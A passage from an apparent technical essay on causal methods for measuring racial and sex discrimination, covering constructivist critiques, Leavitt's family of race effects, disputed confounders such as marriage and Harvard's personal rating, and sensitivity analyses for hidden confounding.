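Kohler-Hausmann thinks that changing the name on a file answers the wrong objection. On a constructivist view, slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law, not biology, created the racial categories of the United States. Skin colour and names are signs of a category that consists of social relations and meanings. A study that changes the sign and holds everything else fixed therefore isolates something other than race. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to estimating the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay while holding history, language and institutions fixed. Doing so removes what makes a country Germany, so no effect of being Germany remains to be estimated.

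The philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend this to perception in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*. They imagine a society that believes in witches. When a woman in a pointed hat waves a stick, onlookers see a witch casting a spell, not a woman waving a stick and, separately, a hat. Perceived race may shape what people see in the same way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite research in which people were more likely to interpret a push as violent when a Black person did the pushing, and other research in which people were more likely to classify someone as Black if that person wore low-status clothing.

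Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is a prosecutor who reads that two suspects, one Black and one white, were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. They say that this comparison, which an analyst would describe as holding neighbourhood fixed, also makes the suspects different, because the prosecutor expects to find the Black suspect there but not the white one.

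### What this does to the two conditions

We label the neighbourhood X because it is disputed whether it belongs in Z or W. An arrow from race to X would mean that race causes people to live in certain places, and an arrow from X to race would mean the reverse. If living in certain places is part of what makes up a racial category, both arrows are wrong, just as it would be wrong to say that being a bachelor causes a man to be unmarried. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) concludes that any causal diagram with race as a single node, separate from factors such as socioeconomic status, rests on an incorrect theory of race.

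Read literally, the no-descendant condition permits adjustment for a variable X that is part of what constitutes race or sex, because the attribute does not cause X. But adjusting for X removes part of the attribute whose effect the analyst wants to estimate. The condition would also have to exclude variables that are part of the attribute.

Conditional ignorability has a different problem: even when it holds, it does not determine whether the estimated effect should be called the effect of race. Among files from Brownsville, Black and white suspects may well have the same potential charging decisions on average, which would make the adjusted gap a correct estimate of a causal effect. On the constructivist view, this is the effect of being an expected or an unexpected person in Brownsville. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that calling a trait a confounder is a moral judgment about which similarities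 entitle people to equal treatment.

The argument is strongest against analysts who claim that their choice of controls is purely statistical, and weaker as a claim that race cannot be separated from other characteristics. A white person arrested in Brownsville is unusual but still white, so membership of a racial category can vary while the neighbourhood stays the same. An ordinary causal model also allows the same fact to mean different things for people of different races. If Y(a, x) is the decision for a suspect of race a from neighbourhood x, the effect of x on the decision can depend on a. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose a new notation to show that a criminal record always belongs to someone of a particular race, but an estimate written in that notation would compare the same pairs of files and give the same number.

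Alternatively, prosecutors may perceive race and then infer the neighbourhood from it, which would make the inferred neighbourhood an ordinary descendant of perceived race. On either account, an analyst estimating the total effect should not hold neighbourhood fixed. The accounts differ on whether the direct effect is a meaningful part of the effect of race. It is if neighbourhood is a descendant of perceived race, but not if neighbourhood belongs to the racial category itself.

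*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) tries to keep both the constructivist theory and the causal model by using a graph with two levels. Race is on the upper level, and its value depends on the lower-level traits that constitute it, as a team's strength depends on its players. Race can then cause worse treatment without being separate from those traits. The researcher still has to decide which traits constitute race.

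Robin Dembroff and others make the constructivist argument about sex. It applies most clearly to sex as a social position and the expectations attached to it. A researcher who means only chromosomal sex at conception is studying a much narrower attribute, though Holland could still ask whether a child conceived with different sex chromosomes would have been the same person.

### Studying one component at a time

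In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) accept that race is a composite and recommend that researchers study a component that can change, such as a name, a dialect or a neighbourhood. A researcher might vary the dialect of callers who ask about a flat and measure how often landlords offer a viewing. The effect of dialect is well defined, and Sen and Wasow would count a difference in offers as evidence of discrimination based on dialect.

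The effects of the components need not add up to an effect of race. Suppose a landlord turns away only callers who have both a certain dialect and an address in a certain district. Changing the dialect then decides the outcome for callers from that district but has no effect for anyone else. Kohler-Hausmann makes a related objection, that the bundle metaphor assumes each component would keep its causal powers after researchers changed the others. A null result for one cue therefore provides little evidence about the rest, and a positive result establishes an effect of that cue only.

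### Changing circumstances instead of race

Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson keep the usual regression but reinterpret its race coefficient. If a study regresses illness on race and childhood poverty, the coefficient on race can be read as the gap in illness that would remain if Black children had the same distribution of poverty as white children. In *Rejoinder* (2014), their reply to critics, they stress that this reading is causal but does not involve altering anyone's race.

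With W for childhood poverty and A = 1 for the disadvantaged group, the remaining gap is

Σ_w E[Y | A = 1, W = w] P(W = w | A = 0) − E[Y | A = 0].

Here is an invented example.

| | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 | Illness in group 0 | Illness in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor in childhood | 10% | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Not poor | 90% | 60% | 10% | 15% |

Illness affects 11.5% of group 0 and 21% of group 1, a gap of 9.5 percentage points. If only 10% of group 1 had been poor in childhood, its rate would be 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 15 = 16.5%. So equalising childhood poverty would remove 4.5 points of the gap and leave 5, which is also the race coefficient in a regression that includes poverty.

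This reading requires poverty to be as good as random within group 1, given whatever else the analyst adjusts for. If poor families also live near busy roads, and pollution causes some of the illness, relieving poverty alone would remove less than 4.5 points. Every level of poverty found in group 0 must also occur in group 1, and "equalising poverty" must refer to a specific intervention, since a cash payment and a move to a new neighbourhood might have different effects. The reading doesn't require race to be as good as random, or the cross-world assumption behind natural direct effects.

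VanderWeele and Robinson point out that the answer depends on the timing of the control variable. Equalising childhood circumstances would also change later schooling and income. Equalising adult income would leave the childhood differences in place, and the analyst would have to adjust for them because they affect both income and health.

Kohler-Hausmann asks why the relationship between race and health should stay the same in a world where the two racial groups were equally rich. If doctors no longer associated being Black with being poor, they might treat Black patients differently. This is a good objection to a prediction about the whole country, but it has less force against a prediction about a programme for a few thousand children, which would hardly change what race means to anyone.

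Researchers can also choose discrimination itself as the mediator. *To what extent could eliminating racial discrimination reduce inequities in mental health* estimates how much less common each health problem would be among Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children if nobody discriminated against them. The estimate corresponds to a hypothetical trial that removes discrimination without changing anyone's race. In most studies of this kind, however, the remaining gap is evidence of inequality whose source is still unknown, and attributing it to any decision-maker would require further evidence.

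### A family of effects

Sen and Wasow, like the constructivists, assume that an effect of race requires holding everything else equal. Thomas Leavitt rejects this assumption in *Which Effect of Race?*.

The unit is one prosecutor reading one case file. A file states the suspect's race, a, and other facts, x, such as the neighbourhood and prior record. Yᵢ(a, x) is the decision that the prosecutor in unit i would make on such a file. Any contrast

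Yᵢ(1, x) − Yᵢ(0, x′)

is an effect of race for that unit, whether or not x and x′ are the same, because it compares two responses by the same prosecutor to differently racialised suspects. Researchers then choose how to average these contrasts. The two extremes are

all-else-equal: Σ_x {E[Y(1, x)] − E[Y(0, x)]} r(x)

within-race: Σ_x E[Y(1, x)] q₁(x) − Σ_x E[Y(0, x)] q₀(x).

Here r is one set of weights for both races, while q₁ and q₀ describe how the other facts are distributed within each race.

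Suppose prosecutors would charge 60% of suspects arrested in Brownsville and 40% of those arrested on the rich, largely white Upper East Side, whatever their race. Suppose also that 80% of Black suspects and 20% of white suspects are arrested in Brownsville, and the rest on the Upper East Side. The all-else-equal effect is zero. The within-race effect is (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40) − (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40) = 56 − 44 = 12 percentage points.

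To estimate a mixed effect, a researcher holds some facts fixed and lets others vary with race. A study of police use of force might hold fixed whether the civilian carried a weapon but let dress and neighbourhood vary, because the law allows officers to respond only to the weapon. Some health studies similarly hold health status fixed and let socioeconomic status differ, because the US Institute of Medicine does not count differences in care as disparities if they arise from clinical need or patients' preferences.

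Leavitt proves that one randomised experiment can estimate every effect in the family. For each kind of file, every prosecutor must have the same chance of receiving it, and every kind that carries weight in the chosen effect must occur. Race need not be independent of the file's other contents, because the researcher averages the responses to each kind of file separately and then applies the chosen weights. For example, the researcher could mark files that show a poor neighbourhood and a long record as Black three quarters of the time, and files that show a rich neighbourhood and no record as Black only a quarter of the time. Researchers often make race independent of everything else in the file and describe this as removing confounding. Leavitt argues that it only selects the all-else-equal effect from the family, provided that the researcher also takes the weights from the design.

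### The campaign experiment

Leavitt applies this to an experiment in which Hispanic adults heard a campaign speech by an invented politician and rated him from 0 to 1. The researchers randomly described him as either a White man named Josh Martin or a Latino man named Josué Martínez. The speech either was entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish in an American or a native accent. The weights come from candidates for the US House of Representatives who advertised in Spanish between 2010 and 2018.

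| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Mean rating, Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Real Anglo candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Real Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |
| Common weights | 48% | 52% |

In the same ratings, the all-else-equal effect of a candidate being Hispanic is −0.01 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.03), and the within-race effect is 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15). A researcher could therefore report either no preference for Hispanic candidates or a clear one, depending on which effect they estimated.

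The second result can be reproduced by multiplying two numbers. Respondents gave a native accent about 0.13 more than an American one, whoever was speaking, and real Hispanic candidates are 79 percentage points more likely to have a native accent, which gives 0.10. So the within-race effect would be just as large if no respondent cared about the candidate's ethnicity. Leavitt would answer that speaking native Spanish is part of being Hispanic as voters understand it, and the experiment partly supports this. When the Anglo candidate spoke native Spanish, 35% of respondents took him to be Hispanic, compared with 8% when he spoke only English. But most respondents still did not take him to be Hispanic.

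The null result also applies only to speeches with some Spanish. When the speech was in English, the Hispanic name and label raised ratings by an estimated 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) among respondents whose perception of the candidate's race they changed. That estimate assumes that the name and label affected ratings only through perceived race and did not change other respondents' impressions of the candidate. It also may not be an all-else-equal effect, since people in a separate survey rated "Josué" as more foreign and more working-class than typical white names.

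Leavitt is right that the within-race effect is causal. Whether it should be called an effect of race depends on which traits belong to the category, and Leavitt leaves that choice to the researcher. A careless or partisan researcher could include almost any trait that is more common in one group.

### Without random assignment

The proof covers experiments, and Leavitt leaves observational studies to future work. With court records, an analyst would have to assume that cases reach prosecutors as if at random, at least within the same office and period. Otherwise, differences among prosecutors bias every effect in the family.

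The unrecorded contents of files matter differently for different effects. Forensic evidence that differs by race among otherwise similar files biases the all-else-equal effect. For the within-race effect, suppose the analyst takes q₁ and q₀ from the records themselves. The formula then becomes

Σ_x E[Y | A = 1, X = x] P(X = x | A = 1) − Σ_x E[Y | A = 0, X = x] P(X = x | A = 0) = E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0],

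which is the raw gap. Missing evidence no longer biases the figure, because the figure now counts every difference between the files as part of the effect of race, including how serious the alleged offences were. Few people would accept that as a measure of discrimination by prosecutors. An analyst who wants to hold seriousness fixed needs a mixed effect, and must then record seriousness well enough to make ignorability plausible. The old problem returns for every trait that the analyst holds fixed.

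Overlap, however, becomes easier to satisfy, because the within-race effect requires only the kinds of file that occur within each group, whereas the all-else-equal effect requires Black and white suspects with the same facts. But the distributions of files within each group describe only people the police arrested, so they may already reflect discrimination.

### What would count as evidence

In the county that Gaebler and colleagues studied, prosecutors charged Black and white suspects at nearly equal rates before and after adjustment. If cases reached prosecutors as if at random, the within-race effect is therefore also close to zero, and Leavitt's choice of effect would matter little there.

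Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would still not accept this as evidence that the prosecutors were fair. If police arrest Black residents more readily, three prior arrests may indicate less wrongdoing by a Black suspect than by a white one, and treating the two alike could be unjust. They apply the same reasoning to a study in which prosecutors charged white people arrested for misdemeanours more often than Black people with the same charges and number of prior arrests. The usual definition counts this as discrimination against white people, but it isn't if prosecutors may properly consider how Black suspects acquired their records.

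Constructivists accept résumé experiments as evidence. Kohler-Hausmann argues that they persuade because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response, whatever their race. Patterns in records, or a single encounter, can be evidence in the same way if someone can explain how the decision drew on the social meaning of race and why that was wrong. This requires more moral argument than courts usually allow, and Kohler-Hausmann deliberately leaves open what justice requires. Two people with different theories of justice could therefore agree on every charging rate and disagree about whether there was discrimination. If researchers reported several effects, or defended one, as Leavitt suggests, these people could at least see where they disagree.

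Courts already make such choices without saying so. In a case that the US Justice Department lost in 2015, its expert analysed 20,059 traffic stops by a North Carolina sheriff's office to see whether deputies treated Latino drivers more harshly after stopping them. The judge objected that the analysis omitted factors such as drivers' reactions to the police. Deputies see a driver's reaction only after the stop begins, when their own conduct may already have provoked it. On the perception view, the reaction is a descendant of the treatment, and the expert was right to omit it. On Kohler-Hausmann's view, the judge also took a position on which differences between drivers justify different treatment, and presented it as a point about statistics.

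## Disputed variables: confounder or effect of the attribute?

Reclassifying one variable from confounder to mediator, or the reverse, can change a finding from severe discrimination to almost none. Berarducci and colleagues came close to showing this when they demonstrated their software, FairMind, by analysing sex and income in the Adult census data twice. The user supplies the data and states which variables are confounders and which are mediators. FairMind computes the effects, and a language model writes a report from those numbers alone. Neither step checks whether the user classified the variables correctly.

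### Two analyses of sex and income

The figures below are the extra chance, in percentage points, that a woman has an income of $50,000 or less.

| | Education analysis | Relationship analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Education | Relationship status, native country |
| Mediators | Working hours | Working hours, occupation |
| Raw gap | About 19 | 17.4 |
| Direct effect | About 16 | −0.5 |

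In the relationship analysis, the total effect is 0.5 points, which Berarducci and colleagues describe as "no substantial discrimination". They attribute 16.9 points, almost all of the gap, to confounding by relationship status.

The other differences between the analyses probably explain little of the contrast. Native country contributed almost nothing. Occupation is a mediator, and mediators don't enter the formula for the total effect. The relationship analysis drops education, but education seems to have accounted for no more than about three points when it was included.

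The raw gap involves no adjustment, so it should be the same in both analyses. It probably differs because FairMind adds one imaginary person at each income level to every combination of the variables, so that no combination is empty. The relationship analysis has about 34,000 combinations for roughly 49,000 real people, so the imaginary people affect the gap far more there.

The imaginary people matter most for husbands. The dataset's documentation lists six relationship categories: husband, wife, own child, other relative, not in family, and unmarried. The total effect formula requires the chance that a woman in the "husband" category has a low income. Such women hardly exist, so the estimate of 50% comes from the imaginary people. In the commonly used training file, 13,193 of 32,561 people are husbands, and about 55% of them have low incomes. The formula therefore implies that husbands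 would be 5 percentage points less likely to have a low income if they were women. Since husbands are about 41% of the file, this should lower the total effect by about 2 points. That reduction is four times the effect that Berarducci and colleagues report, and it does not measure how anyone treats women.

Merging husbands and wives into one "married" category would restore overlap, but it might not change the conclusion, because 45% of the husbands and 48% of the wives in the file have high incomes. It would still be unclear whether marriage is a confounder at all.

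### Marriage and education

Neither marriage nor education causes a person's sex. Because sex is close to random at birth, either variable can be associated with it only if sex affects the variable or if the association comes from which people were included in the data.

Sex plausibly affects both marital status and education. Women tend to marry younger than men and to outlive their husbands, and many of the women in the 1994 data grew up when families and colleges expected women to get less education than men. An analyst who wants the total effect of sex should not adjust for either variable.

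But selection also matters in these data, as Fawkes and colleagues showed. The training file has about eight husbands for every wife, although every legal marriage in the United States in 1994 joined a man and a woman, so much of the association between sex and marriage in the file must come from selection. If sex and marriage both affect who enters the data, adjusting for marriage closes the path sex → entry ← marriage → income. This is a respectable reason to adjust, though not the one Berarducci and colleagues give. The adjustment would still remove any effect of sex that passes through marriage. Education has the same problem if well-educated women were more likely than other women to have paid work.

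Other researchers usually treat marriage as a mediator. Plečko and Bareinboim treat marital and family status, education and work information as mediators in their analysis of 2018 data on US government employees. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* does the same. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2023) treats marital status, education, occupation, hours and type of employer in the Adult data as mediators of the effect of sex. Berarducci and colleagues themselves treat relationship status as a mediator when the attribute is race. That is hard to reconcile with their analysis of sex, because changing a person's sex would turn a husband into a wife, whereas changing their race would not.

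The choice also affects attempts to make an algorithm fair. Ma and colleagues train a model so that its prediction stays nearly the same when a person's mediators change to what they would have been for the other sex and the confounders stay fixed. If relationship status were among the confounders, the model could rely on "husband" to any degree and still meet this requirement.

Marriage matters so much in the Adult data because it strongly predicts income. *Causal generalized linear models via Pearson risk invariance* (2024) estimates that married people in the dataset were roughly seven times as likely as others to be high earners.

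Algorithms that infer causal graphs from data do not settle whether marital status is a confounder or an effect of sex. In *Causal Humility*, one method placed marital and relationship status downstream of sex, and another found a fully directed path to salary from marital status but not from sex. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) describes an automatically generated graph with an arrow from marital status to gender, which means that marital status affects gender. The researchers found this counter-intuitive, and their revised graph has gender affecting marital status.

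### Zip codes

Researchers also classify addresses differently. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as a confounder, whereas Yu and colleagues treat a job applicant's state as a mediator. However, a state is too large to capture segregation between neighbourhoods.

Suppose a lender approves minority applicants 12 percentage points less often than others overall, and 4 points less often within every zip code. If zip code is a confounder and nothing else needs adjusting for, the total effect of race is 4 points. If zip code is a mediator, the total effect is 12 points, 8 of which pass through zip code. The direct effect is 4 points in both cases, so the dispute matters less to a court that asks only how the lender treats similar applicants.

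Both classifications can be right, for different treatments. If the treatment is race from birth, an adult's address may result from it, for example because landlords turned the person away. If the treatment is the lender's perception of race, the address came before it. A lender who never meets applicants may infer race from the zip code, which makes the address a cause of the treatment and a clear confounder. But if the zip code is the lender's only clue, everyone from the same zip code has the same perceived race, and overlap fails.

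### Harvard's personal rating

In 2014, Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard, alleging discrimination against Asian American applicants. Harvard's admissions officers rated applicants on academic, extracurricular, athletic and personal qualities. The personal rating covered traits such as likeability, courage and kindness, and Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings on average than white applicants. The two sides' experts disagreed about whether to adjust for the personal rating.

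*Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) argues against adjusting for the personal rating. Peter Arcidiacono was the plaintiff's expert witness. The analysis covers 142,728 applicants to the classes of 2014 to 2019 and excludes recruited athletes, children of alumni and some other favoured groups. Harvard admitted 5.1% of the Asian American and 4.9% of the white applicants in this sample, but the Asian Americans had much stronger academic records. With the personal rating left out, being Asian American lowered the chance of admission by about one percentage point. Removing that penalty would have raised the Asian American admission rate by 19%.

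Harvard's expert, Card (2018), included the rating in *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D* and found no evidence of bias. Unlike Arcidiacono, Card also kept the athletes and children of alumni, analysed each year separately and adjusted for parents' occupations. To see what the rating contributed, the trial court added one of Arcidiacono's refinements to Card's model and considered it with and without the rating.

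| Model | Without the personal rating | With the personal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Arcidiacono and colleagues | Penalty of about 1 point | More than half the penalty remains |
| Card's model, as the court modified it | Small, statistically significant penalty | Smaller evidence of a penalty, not statistically significant |

Both versions of the modified model put the penalty well below one percentage point.

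The experts disagreed about whether race influenced the rating. Arcidiacono estimated that a typical Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a strong personal rating, and would have had a 21.6% chance without a racial penalty. Card objected that this estimate left out essays and the full text of recommendation letters, which officers had read. Card also saw a double standard, because Arcidiacono attributed Asian Americans' academic and extracurricular ratings being higher than the recorded data could explain to strengths missing from the data, but attributed their lower personal ratings to bias.

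Arcidiacono and colleagues answer that racial groups whose other characteristics predict lower personal ratings receive higher ones. The same is true of the overall rating, in which Harvard acknowledges considering race, but not of the other ratings. They also warn that if courts accept controls like the personal rating, any institution could hide discrimination by inventing a rating that penalises a group.

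The rating may reflect bias and also contain legitimate information. Let A = 1 for Asian American applicants, and let Q be the rating an officer would give without knowing the applicant's race. Suppose the actual rating is R = Q + pA, and the chance of admission depends on cA + dR, where d is positive. The total effect of perceived race is then c + dp. Let g be the difference in average Q between Asian American and white applicants with the same recorded characteristics.

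- A model that includes the rating estimates c, which is correct if p = 0.
- A model that omits it estimates c + dp + dg, which is correct if g = 0.

If p and g are both negative, the true effect lies between the two estimates. If g is positive because Asian American applicants are also stronger in unrecorded ways, omitting the rating understates the penalty. This calculation assumes that the qualities in Q affect admission only through the rating.

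In 2019, the trial court decided that both models were reasonable but that including the rating gave a more comprehensive analysis. It called the statistical evidence inconclusive and found no intentional discrimination. It thought most of the gap in ratings probably came from outside the admissions office, for instance from teachers' recommendations, though slight unconscious bias among officers was possible. In the notation above, g is negative and p may be slightly negative. On the court's account, the true effect would therefore lie between the two models' estimates, and the model with the rating could not by itself rule out discrimination by Harvard.

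The plaintiff challenged no other modelling choice on appeal, according to the appeals court's opinion, *Students for Fair Admissions v. President & Fellows of Harvard*. The court upheld the verdict in 2020. It recognised that omitting a rating that is merely correlated with race can create a false appearance of discrimination, and that including a rating that race influences can hide real discrimination. The Supreme Court struck down Harvard's race-conscious admissions policy in June 2023, as *Racial Stereotypes About Asian Americans and the Challenge to Race-Conscious Admissions* recounts, but its ruling did not settle which regression was right.

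### Occupation and the wage gap

Arcidiacono and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn in which American women working full time earned about 20% less than men, and about 9% less after adjustment for many characteristics of workers and their jobs. If being a woman affects which occupation a person enters, the resulting loss of pay is part of the total effect of sex, although people sometimes treat the 9% as discrimination and the rest of the gap as explained. The 9% may also differ from the direct effect of sex, because occupation and pay can share unrecorded causes.

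Occupation is easier to defend as a control in a study of one employer. A hospital that hires a trained nurse did not choose that person's profession, so a study of how the hospital responds to applicants' sex can hold profession fixed. This defense does not cover job title, which the employer assigns, as with job grade in the earlier example. Arcidiacono and colleagues use the wage figures to argue that a 19% penalty is large, but the adjusted figure is open to the same objection they raise against the personal rating.

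### How to classify a variable

Analysts can resolve many of these disputes before they see any results.

1. State what the treatment is and when it happens. It might be sex from birth, or a recruiter's perception of sex on opening an application.
2. For each variable, imagine changing the attribute at that moment and letting later events follow. If the variable could then have a different value for the same person, it is a descendant.
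3. If it could not, ask whether the variable helps to block a backdoor path and whether adjusting for it would open another.
4. If people could reasonably disagree about the answer, repeat the analysis under each defensible classification. Keep the records, the other variables and the estimation method the same, so that only the disputed choice can change the result.

| Variable | Treatment: race or sex from birth | Treatment: a decision-maker's first perception |
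|---|---|---|
| Education | Possible descendant | Already fixed |
| Marital status | Possible descendant | Already fixed |
| Adult zip code | Possible descendant of race | Already fixed, and may influence the perception |
| Occupation | Possible descendant | Already fixed, unless the decision-maker assigns it |
| Personal rating | Possible descendant | Possible descendant if the rater knew the attribute |

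"Already fixed" settles only step 2. An analyst still has to ask whether the variable belongs among the controls.

A variable recorded before the decision can still be a descendant of the treatment if the treatment came before the variable took its value. Harvard's officers recorded the personal rating before the admissions committee voted but after they could see the applicant's race. Similarly, a job applicant's sex could have affected whether they earned a degree, even if they earned it twenty years before applying. A variable recorded after the decision may also be unaffected by it. For example, an employer might record an applicant's date of birth only after hiring them.

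Some variables are both affected by the attribute and a source of confounding. Adult address is an example when the treatment is race from birth. Family history may affect both a person's race and where the family lives, which affects the person's adult address. Race may also affect adult address through housing discrimination. Adjusting for adult address removes part of the effect of race, but leaving it out keeps a backdoor path open. Adjusting for childhood address instead could close that path without removing the effect of later discrimination, provided it doesn't open another path, as birthplace can.

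For the Harvard rating, an analyst could ask new readers to rate the same files with the applicants' race removed. This would measure Q directly, although race would be hard to remove from essays that discuss it. If the variable confounds a mediator and the outcome, sequential g-estimation may help. If neither remedy is available, the analyst can only report a range of estimates and the assumptions behind each one.

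*Causal Humility* proposes a standard record for such results, called a Causal Card. It lists the claim, the causal models considered, the main assumptions and omissions, and whether the finding survives under the alternatives. It also classifies the claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and records what the institution decided. The example card for the Adult data classifies the claim as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" because the three methods gave conflicting results.

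A classification isn't worth reporting if it implies something impossible, such as that becoming a husband makes someone male. An analyst of the Adult data could instead merge husbands and wives into one category and report two estimates of the total effect of sex on income. One would treat marriage as a consequence of sex and not adjust for it, and the other would adjust for marriage because of selection. If the two estimates differed by anything close to 16 points, the analyst should conclude that the size of the effect can't be determined from these records.

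## How much hidden confounding would change the conclusion

An analyst can classify every recorded variable correctly and still miss one that nobody recorded. The records don't show how large the resulting error is, but the analyst can work out which effects cannot be identified when a given kind of hidden cause is present, and how strong that cause would have to be to overturn a finding.

### Which effects survive

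The Standard Fairness Model assumes no hidden common causes between five pairs of variable groups. In an appendix to their 2022 work, Plečko and Bareinboim relax these assumptions one at a time and ask which effects can still be identified from the records.

| Hidden cause shared by | Total and spurious effects | Direct and indirect effects | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediators and outcome | Still determined | Lost | Split up the mediators |
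| Confounders and outcome | Lost | Lost | Split up the confounders |
| Attribute and mediators | Lost | Lost | Split up the mediators |
| Confounders and mediators | Lost | Lost | Split up both |
| Attribute and outcome | Lost | Lost | None within the model |

In the rows that involve confounders, the hidden cause can bias the estimate even though it doesn't directly affect the attribute. A hidden cause shared by age and approval can keep a backdoor path open whether or not the analyst adjusts for age, as with birthplace earlier.

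Splitting up a set of variables sometimes helps. Suppose the confounders are age and region, age affects region, and the hidden cause affects only region and approval. If group membership is linked to region only through age, holding age fixed blocks the path, and the usual formula works with both variables in it. Splitting up the mediators may reveal one that carries the whole effect and shares no hidden cause with the attribute or the outcome. An analyst can then estimate the effect in two steps, from attribute to mediator and from mediator to outcome. Both remedies require the analyst to draw the arrows that the Standard Fairness Model lets them leave out.

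When a hidden cause affects both the attribute and the outcome, Plečko and Bareinboim point to experimental data or to methods that give a range of values. The table does not distinguish weak hidden causes from strong ones. In both cases the records no longer determine the effect exactly, but a weak hidden cause may hardly change the estimate.

### The omitted-variable formula

Let U be the unrecorded variable, and suppose the regression that the analyst would like to run is

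Y = τA + γU + e,

after removing from each variable whatever the recorded confounders Z predict. The error e is uncorrelated with A and U. Without U, the coefficient on A is

cov(A, Y)/var(A) = cov(A, τA + γU + e)/var(A) = τ + γ cov(A, U)/var(A) = τ + γδ.

So the bias is γδ, where γ is the effect of U on the outcome and δ is the imbalance in U between the groups. With two groups and no other covariates, δ is the average of U in group 1 minus its average in group 0.

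Take a lender that approves 58% of applicants in group 0 and 54% in group 1, a gap of 4 percentage points. Suppose that having a guarantor raises the chance of approval from 50% to 70%, and that 40% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 have one. The expected rates are then 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58% and 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54%. The guarantors account for the whole gap, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Other combinations leave different gaps, in percentage points:

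| Factor raises approval by | 10 points more common in group 0 | 20 points more common | 40 points more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 points | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 40 points | 0 | −4 | −12 |

A negative figure means that the lender favours group 1. If the factor were more common in group 1, the true gap would be larger than 4 points, so hidden confounding alone is no reason to think that an estimate exaggerates discrimination.

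Both factors in the formula are what remains after adjusting for the variables already in the analysis. If applicants with guarantors also have higher incomes and the regression includes income, only the part of the imbalance in guarantors that income doesn't predict still matters.

The formula holds whether U is a confounder or a mediator. If the treatment is race from birth, and past discrimination left some families too poor to guarantee a loan, the 4-point gap could be the correct total effect.

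### Rosenbaum's odds bound

Jerome Cornfield and colleagues asked in 1959 how strongly an unrecorded trait would have to be associated with both smoking and lung cancer to explain the link between them. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) distinguishes two approaches that analysts have used since. They can assume a strength of confounding and compute the range of possible effects, or they can find the strength that would explain the effect away.

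Paul Rosenbaum's method assumes a limit on how much a hidden variable can change the odds of belonging to group 1. For two people with the same recorded characteristics, one person's odds are at most Γ times the other's. If Γ = 1, group membership is effectively random among people with the same recorded characteristics. If a pair of such people contains one member of each group, each person's chance of being the one in group 1 is between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ).

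Suppose an analyst matches loan applicants in this way and finds 1,000 pairs in which the lender approved one applicant and refused the other. In 600 of them, the approved applicant was from group 0. If the lender ignores group, a split this uneven would almost never happen by chance when Γ = 1. With Γ = 1.3, the applicant from group 0 could have up to a 56.5% chance of being the approved one, and a split at least this uneven would still have a probability of only about 1.4%. With Γ = 1.4, that probability rises to 15%. The finding therefore withstands hidden confounding of up to about Γ = 1.3.

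A finding that fails at Γ = 1.4 may still survive a real hidden factor with a larger Γ. This is because Γ limits only the link between the hidden variable and the group, and the calculation allows that variable to predict approval almost perfectly. If the groups are equally large, the guarantor in the earlier example corresponds to a Γ of about 2.7, since the odds of belonging to group 1 are 20 to 40 for applicants with a guarantor and 80 to 60 for the rest. But having a guarantor does not predict approval almost perfectly.

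Many related bounds exist. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) describes a general model that includes Rosenbaum's model and the marginal sensitivity model, which some of the fairness methods below build on. In all of these models, assuming no hidden confounding gives a single value for the effect, and a larger Γ gives a wider interval.

### The robustness value

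Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett rewrote the omitted-variable formula so that nobody has to choose units for a variable that nobody measured. Let R²(Y) be the share of the remaining variation in the decision that U explains, once group and Z are in the regression. Let R²(A) be the share of the remaining variation in group membership that U explains, given Z. As Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, sets out, the size of the bias is

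√[R²(Y) × R²(A)/(1 − R²(A))] × s(Y)/s(A),

where s(Y) and s(A) are the standard deviations of what remains of the decision and of group membership.

The robustness value is the strength r that would reduce the estimate to zero if U were equally strong on both sides. Put r in place of both shares and set the bias equal to the estimate. With f for the size of the estimate multiplied by s(A)/s(Y), this gives

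r/√(1 − r) = f, so r² + f²r − f² = 0, and r = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

For the lender, s(A) is 0.5 and s(Y) is about 0.496, so f is 0.04 and the robustness value r is about 4%. A hidden factor that explained 4% of the variation in both approval and group membership would remove the gap. A factor that explained less than 4% of one would have to explain more than 4% of the other to have the same effect. The guarantor, for example, explains 3.3% of the variation in approval and 4.8% of the variation in group membership.

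Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting an extreme case in which U explains all the remaining variation in the decision. In that case, U would need to explain only 0.16% of the variation in group membership to erase the lender's gap.

These percentages look alarming partly because the gap is small. A 20-point gap between approval rates of 60% and 40% has a robustness value of about 18%. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval but does not raise either figure.

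### Benchmarks, and how they mislead

Few people know whether 4% is a lot, so analysts compare the hidden factor with a variable they recorded, as Gaebler and colleagues did in their charging study. An analyst of loans might ask how the estimate would change if the hidden factor were as strong as income, or twice as strong.

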